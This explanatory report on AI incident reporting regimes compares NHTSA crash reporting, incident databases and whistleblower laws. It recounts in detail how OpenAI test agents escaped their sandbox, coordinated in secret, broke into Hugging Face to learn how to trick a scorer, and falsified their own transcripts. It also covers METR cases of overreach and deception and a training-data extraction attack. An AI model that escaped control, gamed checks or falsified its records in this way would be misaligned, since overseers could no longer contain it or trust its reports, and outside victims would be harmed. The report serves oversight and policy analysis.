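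NHTSA's scheme, which dates from 2021, takes the opposite approach. Companies must report a serious crash within five days if a self-driving system, or a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while a human watches the road, was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash is serious if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or the vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For self-driving vehicles, a crash also counts as serious if a vehicle needs towing. For self-driving vehicles only, companies also report many lesser crashes monthly, including those likely to have caused more than $1,000 in damage.

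NHTSA estimates in a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), that it will receive 9,574 submissions a year: 5,425 first reports about self-driving vehicles, 3,704 about driver-assistance systems, and 445 updates. Companies spend about two hours of staff time on each, or roughly 19,200 hours and $2.4 million a year in total. The estimated hours fell from 31,319 because NHTSA stopped requiring duplicate reports and reports of some minor crashes in 2025.

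AI regulators could copy two features of the scheme. NHTSA defines a crash by physical impact, which leaves companies little room for judgement about what to report. Companies must also report an allegation as soon as they receive it, even if they haven't verified it. NHTSA publishes the data every month and names each company. But companies can ask it to keep three items confidential, including the written account of what happened, which is often what an outside researcher would most want to read.

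Several people who commented on the scheme asked NHTSA to require reports of near misses or independent verification. NHTSA refused, saying that near-miss reports would add to companies' work and that verification would delay reports. It looks for crashes that companies haven't reported by checking police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, and it can demand more information when it investigates. The scheme currently rests on an order to named companies, but NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

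One system rarely serves both learning and accountability well, because people report more freely when they are promised they won't be named or penalized, and accountability may require both. If the FAA could use every near-miss report to suspend a license, pilots would send fewer of them. If NHTSA removed companies' names and ruled out penalties, companies might write franker reports, but the public couldn't see whose cars had crashed, and the regulator would find it harder to force a recall. Wei and Heim conclude that governments may need several systems, each with a single goal. In 2024 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, similarly proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting.

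The US government is starting to build an incident reporting system for AI. NIST is one of the agencies that will receive voluntary reports under the October guidance. Like NASA, it isn't a regulator, which should make it easier to confide in. But Hoefer also reports that a White House task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and assigned a senior military official to design the process. Developers may reasonably wonder whether a candid near-miss report to one part of the government will be shared with others.

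### Three public collections of AI incidents

Most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from unofficial collections. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide what to include. By 2024 it held more than 2,000 reports, though a single incident can have several reports. According to RockCyber, a security blog, Stanford's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, launched in 2023, instead searches the web for news stories about AI incidents and classifies them.

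Both depend heavily on events becoming public, so they are likely to overlook incidents inside companies, near misses, and rejections where the applicant never learned that software made the decision. A journalist might write about one suicide linked to a chatbot but will probably never hear of the 1,400 unsafe replies a month from the chatbot run by Larch, the invented company. Manufacturers in other industries have also used confidential settlements to hide defects from the public. The most frequent contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society groups, which can't see inside companies. Eight of the nine industries Wei and Heim examined supplement independent databases with other kinds of reporting.

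The severity of even well-documented incidents is hard to grade. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a trial where two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated the severity of ten incidents from the database. Their agreement scored 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tracker uses language models to classify cases, and several matched or beat this low score. Ten incidents is a small sample, but ratings would need to agree much more closely than this before readers could rely on a chart showing a rise in "severe" incidents.

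METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller and more specialized collection. In June 2026 it held 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests, took 24 from public documents, and received two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to hide this). In 25 cases the agent did both. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence in its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that did erase its logs would be much less likely to appear in the collection.

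Of METR's 44 cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may account for more cases only because it publishes more about its models' misbehavior, not because its models misbehave more often. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or catch.

### Why counts mislead

Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 incidents in one year and people report 5% of them, so the database receives 50 reports. The next year, developers improve their safeguards and the number of incidents falls to 600, while a new reporting form and more press attention raise the reporting rate to 15%. The database now receives 90 reports. A newspaper could accurately write that reports of AI incidents had risen by 80%, even though incidents had fallen by 40%.

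The rise from 233 to 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database could have a similar explanation, at least in part. It could also reflect more people using AI or more harm per user, and the count alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Comparing two independent lists of incidents can give a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Suppose a developer's logs show 60 incidents, users report 50, and 10 are on both lists. Users then reported one in six of the incidents in the logs. If they also reported one in six of all incidents, there were about 300 in total, of which about 200 are on neither list. The true number would be higher if conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists.

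NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the regulator publishes its data, warns that a carmaker whose vehicles automatically send it crash data may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to call. Companies also don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far these travel. If one company reports 40 crashes over 20 million miles and another reports 10 over two million, the first has four times as many crashes but less than half the crash rate. AI developers would need to publish some measure of use, such as the number of agent sessions, before anyone could compare their incident rates.

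### GovAI's seven reforms

Present reporting rules did little to reveal 2026's most serious incidents. The public learned of them from outside researchers, government evaluators, companies that agents had broken into, and developers' own announcements, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. California officials said that even OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold. The brief, which Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026, proposes seven reforms to American state and EU rules:

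1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an action to the agent that took it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbors to encourage early, candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and spread the lessons across the industry.

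Near misses are valuable because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm, and less than 1% did major harm. A regulator that heard only about major harm would have missed more than 99% of these incidents. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

The same figures support the objection that officials would receive more reports than they could handle, since ten harmful events could come with 3,000 near misses. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions when it tested companies' models for its February to March 2026 assessment, and chose only the 18 most interesting for its catalogue. After reading thousands of reports, NHTSA decided that those about minor crashes were less likely to lead to anything useful, and it narrowed its reporting scheme.

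But NHTSA can ignore near misses because it receives thousands of crash reports a year. A regulator of frontier AI that waited for comparable harm might have almost nothing to study until a catastrophe. The better way to avoid overload is a narrow, objective trigger like the one NHTSA uses for crashes. For example, a rule could require a report whenever an agent under test acts on a live system outside the test. That rule would have covered both the police tip and the visa applications, without requiring a report each time a model cheats on a coding puzzle. NIST's wording, a "reasonably foreseeable" risk, leaves a company more room to decide that an incident doesn't need to be reported.

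Wei and Heim note that near-miss systems are usually voluntary, and that experts agree companies shouldn't be punished for reporting their own near misses. A mandatory rule could follow this principle by penalizing companies only for failing to report.

Large developers can afford to report incidents. NHTSA's scheme costs companies about $250 per report, or $22,000 a year on average. Reconstructing what an AI agent did would take much longer than preparing one of these reports. If a developer filed 50 reports a year and spent 100 hours on each, it would pay about $630,000 at NHTSA's hourly rate. That is 0.13% of $500 million, the yearly revenue above which most of the state laws' duties apply. If ten developers each filed 50 reports a year and officials spent ten hours reading each one, the government would need about three full-time staff. Independent investigations would cost far more,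 so GovAI sensibly reserves them for the most serious cases.

The strongest evidence is for having the reporting system cover internal use and testing. Both Anthropic incidents happened during tests. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) points out that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. These incidents could have been found earlier, but companies looked for them only after a scandal.

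Like a duty to publish test results, a duty to report incidents could make a company less eager to look for them. The preservation rule would help by letting an investigator search the logs later, even if the company hadn't. It would also counter a practice that Wei and Heim describe in other industries, where firms that fear lawsuits deliberately keep fewer records. Safe harbors aim to reduce that fear. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would report more if courts couldn't obtain their reports. The main drawback of preserving logs is the loss of privacy, so a rule should probably require full records of what agents do during tests, which involve few real users, and less detail about ordinary conversations.

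Tracing actions to agents would let victims report what developers miss. If the false tip had carried a reliable mark showing that an Anthropic model sent it, the Philadelphia police could have called the company in July. Such marks would be much harder to enforce on models that anyone can download and alter. Matias and Zhang describe a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that these models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No developer would be watching the logs of such a worm, so most of GovAI's reforms wouldn't apply to it. Matias and Zhang argue for independent reporting as well.

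GovAI's last reform deals with what happens after a report arrives, which current systems often neglect. NHTSA tracks repairs through separate recall rules and publishes the results, so a car owner can see whether a manufacturer has fixed a defect. Frontier developers have only their voluntary agreement through the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), it covers flaws that could compromise safety or security, unauthorized access to models, and dangerous capabilities. A model that goes from a broken practice form to a real government website doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, but a rival running the same kind of test would want to know about it before the same thing happened there.

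## How can users, researchers and employees report what a company misses?

A company can warn its rivals only about failures it knows of, and automated monitoring misses many. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. It found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in the generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The AI services also had more false alarms, 11.0% against 3.8%.

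Many of the monitors were adapted from tools for ordinary software. One monitor in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. It would miss a chatbot recommending the wrong dose of a medicine, because the call itself succeeds. Chen and colleagues found that users were often the ones who noticed bad output. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so better monitoring may now catch more of these errors.

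The 38.3% doesn't measure the share of harms that monitoring misses. The "people" include Microsoft's own engineers, and most of the serious incidents were slow or broken services rather than harmful answers. The data also excludes incidents that nobody noticed. Sidhu and colleagues argue that companies may be unable to detect some harms with diffuse effects, and so depend entirely on reports from the people affected. For example, the unfair rejection of a good applicant looks like any other rejection in a hiring tool's logs.

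### Complaints from users

A complaint channel needs to be open to people who have never used the product. Larch, the invented company, had a safety filter that read only the last few messages of a conversation. Suppose the filter missed dangerous advice that Larch's chatbot gave a suicidal man three hours into a conversation, and his sister discovered it. She couldn't report it with the thumbs-down button beneath the reply, because she has no account. The Philadelphia police weren't Anthropic's customers either when they received a false tip from its model.

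Larch then has to find the conversation and get the complaint to someone who can tell whether the model or the filter caused the problem. This can be slow. At Microsoft, AI incidents took about 70% longer to resolve than others. Chen and colleagues link the delay to human reports, which staff often had to pass from one team to another. A form that attached the conversation and the model version, with the user's permission, would help.

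Larch also needs to look for patterns across its complaints. If one in 50 of its 1,400 unsafe replies a month led to a complaint, it would receive 28 a month. That count would be a poor measure of how common the harm is, but if 24 of the complaints involved conversations hundreds of messages long, Larch could have found the weakness in its filter months before its September check. Some complaints might also concern people whose distress Larch's software never detected.

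Governments could collect complaints too. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a reporting system like those for medicines, which would take reports from both developers and users. Reporting would at first be compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events, because a broad or vague duty could discourage people from reporting or overwhelm officials with poor reports. California already lets the public report critical safety incidents, but the advice to the woman's brother wouldn't count as one.

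The public can see very little of what happens to complaints. The three state frontier laws don't require a developer to answer complaints or publish how many it receives. The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter with social media companies. It requires all but the smallest platforms to publish the number of complaints about their moderation decisions, the median time they took to decide those complaints, and how often they reversed the original decisions.

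Larch could publish similar figures, along with complaints per million conversations. Most individual complaints should stay private because they contain conversations like the brother's. Larch could still publish a short account of each flaw found through complaints and the date it was fixed.

### Flaw reports from researchers

Users usually find flaws by accident, while researchers look for them. In software security, researchers often practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling the company first and publishing after it has had time to fix the flaw. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it reproduce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers followed the same practice, telling OpenAI in August and publishing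 in November, 90 days later.

Testing an AI model can look just like misusing it. To learn whether a chatbot will help with a nerve agent, a researcher has to ask it for that help, which probably breaks the terms of service. The company could then suspend the researcher's account or sue. Even invited testers depend on access that the company can withdraw if they find something inconvenient, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

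*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting the practices of software security to AI. Under its proposals, a report would travel roughly as follows:

1. The researcher follows published rules of engagement, which forbid such things as harming real users, and fills in a standard form. It records the system and version, how to reproduce the flaw, and which policy or expectation the behavior violates.
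2. The company accepts the report even if it concerns harmful output rather than a conventional security bug. It also offers a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who followed the rules.
3. A coordination center passes the report to other developers and businesses whose products may have the same flaw.
4. The company makes its repairs, and the flaw can then become public without helping attackers as much.

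The third step is especially important for AI because a prompt that defeats one chatbot often works on others. A researcher who found Larch's flaw would naturally tell Larch, but any company whose filter reads only the last few messages would need the same warning.

The rules of engagement help prevent criminals from claiming safe harbor by saying they were researchers once they are caught. Someone who had collected weapons instructions for months without reporting anything, for example, would not have followed the rules. One company's promise of safe harbor doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies, so full protection for researchers would take legislation.

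Companies offer parts of this system. Many run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI offered up to $25,000 for a single method that got past their biological safeguards on a whole set of questions. These offers were open only to people the companies accepted, and OpenAI made its testers sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that no company gives real protection to researchers who probe its systems independently. Their co-author Karl Koch runs an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, so they may set a high bar for "real" protection.

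Anyone can check a company's public bounty rules to see which flaws it will pay for and whether it promises not to sue testers. To judge whether the company acts on reports, outsiders would also need to know how many it received, how many it confirmed and how long repairs took. The company could publish most individual reports after fixing the flaws, as software companies commonly do. A tester who planned to publish on a fixed date would put pressure on the company to fix a flaw it preferred to leave alone, but a tester bound by an NDA can't do this.

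### Warnings from employees

Employees know about unreleased models, tests left out of system cards and arguments over whether to launch. They also have the most to lose by speaking. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned because he wouldn't sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. William Saunders, another former employee, told the Senate that the agreement also barred people from revealing that they had signed it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public.

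SB 53 gives employees two kinds of protection. The first covers reports of lawbreaking. Any employee, whatever their job, may report a suspected violation to the government or a manager, and the company may not retaliate if the employee had reasonable cause to believe the violation occurred. This extends an older California law to violations of SB 53, such as a company ignoring its own safety framework or making misleading statements about it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes this as the law's major success, because employees can now tell at least the authorities when a company's safety claims are false.

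The second protection covers warnings about dangers when no law has been broken. It applies only to "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The danger must also meet SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage). The employee can warn the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act. The protection doesn't cover warnings to journalists or the public, so it wouldn't apply to a public letter like the one from 2024.

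Large developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Every quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, excluding any officer or director whom the report accuses. Employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause. If the company identified and fired someone who had acted in good faith but lacked reasonable cause, that person would have no claim under this part of the law.

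Retaliation is hard to prove. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a planned launch. It said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and gave another reason, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, but the employee can also sue.

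### The dispute over whom SB 53 leaves out

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the bill's later changes, and the San Francisco Public Press traces much of the narrowing to a few days in early September 2025. AI companies often use contractors to test their models, but the final law doesn't protect those contractors or outside evaluators.

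Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, also objects to the harm threshold, which she calls unprecedented. The Institute for Law & AI points out that 49 expected deaths would not meet the threshold. Unless Larch had broken a law, an engineer who warned the state about its 1,400 unsafe replies a month would also be unprotected, because any deaths would be separate incidents.

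SB 53 protects covered employees who warn of a catastrophe in advance, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The San Francisco Public Press therefore goes too far when it says in a table that the law doesn't protect employees before harm occurs, as does Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy, who told it that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". But employees must still guess, before they report, whether a court would agree that the danger was large enough and that their job was covered.

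Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, the advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version, saying that protecting too many people would lead to more unfair use of the protections and that AI companies had legitimate worries about their trade secrets. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called it a "bold new step" because it protected warnings about lawful but unsafe practices. But the San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railroads already protected such warnings, and covered contractors too. Wiener said he couldn't recall the details when asked to explain the late amendments.

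The trade-secret argument is weak because SB 53 protects only reports to officials and people inside the company, and it exempts employees' reports from the public records law. Safety staff understand the risks and will probably make better-informed reports. That is a better reason to favor them, but it applies equally to a contractor whose job is to attack the model.

A warning may achieve little even when the law protects the person who gives it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law, and that no federal agency has established authority over these risks.

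### Protection elsewhere

Congress has not filled the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Both were still proposals in August.

| | Status | Who is protected | Warnings about dangers that break no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force | Employees | Covered employees only, and only for catastrophic risks |
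| New York's general law | In force | Employees and contractors | Any substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
| Federal amendment | Proposed | Employees and contractors | As in New York, plus national security |
| European Union | In force | Employees, contractors, volunteers and others who learn of a violation through work | Generally no |

The federal amendment would protect the Larch engineer without requiring a forecast of 50 deaths, but it would still leave gaps. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the original bill might not protect evaluators hired to test models, or employees who report violations of state AI law. Unpaid researchers would have no protection. It is also unclear whether a court would treat taking back an employee's equity as retaliation, and Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to add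 a sentence saying that it is.

They also want it to ban silencing agreements outright. The federal proposals would stop a company from enforcing an NDA against a whistleblower, but an employee who doesn't know this may stay quiet. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, addresses this by making it illegal even to impose such an agreement. One company paid an $18 million penalty in a fiscal year 2024 case. SB 53 already forbids developers to make contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports.

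Some whistleblower groups fear that Congress will pass these protections in exchange for overriding state AI laws. In a coalition letter, Transparency International U.S. (2025) rejected any such deal because it would leave employees with fewer violations to report and less hope that anyone would act on their reports.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It requires companies with at least 50 workers to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. It also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, which matters because couples often both work for AI companies. The EU's AI Office has run a channel for anonymous reports since November 2025.

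By January 1, 2027, California's attorney general must begin publishing anonymized yearly figures on reports from covered employees. The figures won't include reports that stay inside a company, though a developer could publish how many of those it received, how many it resolved and how long that took. A low number might mean that employees had few concerns or that they were afraid to raise them. The reports should generally stay confidential, because in a small safety team even an anonymous description can reveal who made the report. But a company could safely publish its internal reporting policy and the standard agreement it asks departing employees to sign, and anyone could then check whether the agreement forbids them to criticize the company.

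## What did the investigation of the 2026 Hugging Face breach reveal?

Some OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in July 2026. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. The attack also tested how much outsiders could learn about a failure inside an AI company when the company held nearly all the evidence.

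The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it in an environment that was supposed to have no open route to the internet. It had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking so that the results would show the models' full ability. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been working alone found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face to look for something that would help them pass. Between July 11 and 13 they took control of parts of its systems and copied four private code repositories, among other data.

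About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

### Who knew what, and when

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents in training leave each other messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team, which sees some of this |
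| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to ExploitGym agents that are exchanging messages | On-call responders, who advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal service | Incident responders; their leaders don't grasp the significance of the messages |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests after making repairs | OpenAI |
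| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off | Hugging Face, which doesn't know whose agents they are |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach | The public |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | Both companies, neither aware of the connection |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the test | OpenAI's security staff, who see no link to Hugging Face |
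| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were involved | The public |

OpenAI's report gives no dates for its notices to the authorities. A spokesperson told Bloomberg in July that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government bodies, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

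Hugging Face's records helped establish what had happened. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and it had come across an OpenAI address during its investigation. OpenAI didn't control that evidence, so it would have had trouble denying the connection.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even if that is right, the alert would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the agents for good. Staff had already received alerts two weeks before the break-in and again six days before it. After the first, they let the test continue, and after the second, OpenAI restarted its tests within two days.

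OpenAI now also expects on-call teams to pause an activity after the most serious kind of alert, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The June 27 alert was genuine, so this rule should have stopped the test if it had been in force and someone had classed the alert as serious enough. An auditor could check whether OpenAI follows the rule by comparing the times of alerts and pauses.

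### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI published its 37-page report on the same day that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published a 91-page analysis (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). That analysis is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

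| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | OpenAI, with lawyers and outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike | Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood |
| Period | April 20 to late July | Officially June 26 to July 13, but almost all the evidence dates from July 7 or later |
| Main questions | How the break-in happened, why safeguards failed, how training contributed and what OpenAI will change | How the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together |
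| Evidence | Internal records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, more than 70,000 of their messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Outside its scope | OpenAI's procedures for responding to misbehavior in training and testing, which it is reviewing separately | Whether safeguards worked, how far the damage went, and how well OpenAI investigated and made repairs |

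The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't query the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either.

The investigators also had more text than they could read themselves. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each had been only one million tokens long (about 750,000 words), reading them all at 250 words a minute would have taken one person more than 30 working years. So the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading and checked what they could by hand.

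Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label, and the AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no outright lies but say they might have missed some. They think a careful human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, so their totals are better read as estimates.

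### How the investigators tested for missing evidence

OpenAI chose the first 80 or so transcripts that the investigators saw and added about 200 more on request. The investigators couldn't tell from the transcripts alone what was missing, but they also had a copy of the agents' message board to check them against. They drew 100 messages at random, found 15 about the attack, and looked in the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They found the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

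OpenAI had earlier declined to collect a fuller set of transcripts because it would take too long, and the investigators had agreed to publish with a warning about the gap. After the check, OpenAI invited them back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. The investigators drew another 100 messages. This time they traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them, and nearly all the others to a likely author.

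On their third visit, the investigators learned from the fuller set that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, so that a transcript showed a result the listed command had not produced. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained these false results. The falsifications they found were all small, obvious trials, meant to fool the test's automated scorer rather than people. The report would have left this out if the investigators had stopped after two visits.

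The check has a weakness because OpenAI also supplied the copy of the message board, and agents had gained administrator rights over the board the day before OpenAI made that copy. Wijk and colleagues looked for signs that agents had altered or deleted messages and think they probably had not. Any auditor who receives records selected by a company could use the same method if a second record of the same events exists.

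### Where the two reports differ

Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement didn't cover checking it. Nobody reconciled the two accounts, which differ on at least two points.

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents wanted to find out how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, an AI classified about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' work. The investigators didn't have time to check this classification carefully, and the two motives often overlapped. The difference matters for prevention because a company that believed its agents wanted the answers might just hide the answers better, which would do little to stop agents that wanted to trick the scorer.

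The two accounts also differ on the falsified records. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see," but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both could be true, since OpenAI makes its claim in a passage largely about training, and its monitors may use different logs. Because OpenAI plans to rely heavily on such monitoring, it should explain which logs the agents could alter.

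Neither report explains OpenAI's decisions before the break-in or shows whether the team that noticed the messages in May told anyone senior. OpenAI doesn't say why its responders thought the test could continue on June 27, or who approved the restart on July 7. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. CrowdStrike helped validate "key findings", but OpenAI doesn't say which ones. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the outside investigators did a good job but hardly discussed OpenAI's organizational failures.

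### Why California received no mandatory report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

The breach could have qualified as only the last of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The law excludes only tests designed to provoke that deception, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, although KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The state could still argue that agents trying to fool an automated scorer weren't deceiving OpenAI, or that the added risk of a catastrophe was too small to qualify.

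Snow also gave this verdict five days before the investigators' third visit, when they learned that agents had successfully falsified records.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." That is sensible for an ordinary data theft, but in this incident a developer's own models had escaped its control and attacked another company. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the vetoed bill would have covered the incident.

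Even a mandatory report would have stayed confidential. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation. Unlike METR, his office has the legal power to demand records, including those from May and June.

### What notifying the EU set in motion

OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be.

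The notice didn't lead to immediate penalties, partly because the European Commission's enforcement powers took effect only on August 2. The Commission can now impose fines, demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Euronews. So notification eventually led officials to ask for more, but the AI Office has no duty to publish the answers.

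Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Act's duties apply mainly to companies that put models on the European market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model that drove the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, which gives the EU a stronger claim than if only an unreleased model had been involved.

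A company can tell the AI Office about an incident without filing a formal report. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had been in contact about the "RubyGems" incident but had filed no official report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI did file a report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring and used to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission wouldn't reveal when it received the report. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report "without undue delay."

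The public learned of the wiki incident from Reuters in September. OpenAI's August report covers earlier warning signs in some detail but doesn't mention it. Hugging Face had noticed and announced the attack on its systems, but nobody was closely watching the wiki, a dormant website.

### Was the outside review independent?

METR took no payment from OpenAI, as is its policy, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a description of the investigation's scope and terms. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. Their private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30.

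A commenter on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted to the forum LessWrong argued that a review on these terms "cannot be called an independent report in any sense." OpenAI could cut what it disliked, and it could refuse METR access next time. The second pressure may be stronger, because METR has no legal right to return. The investigators acknowledge worrying that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

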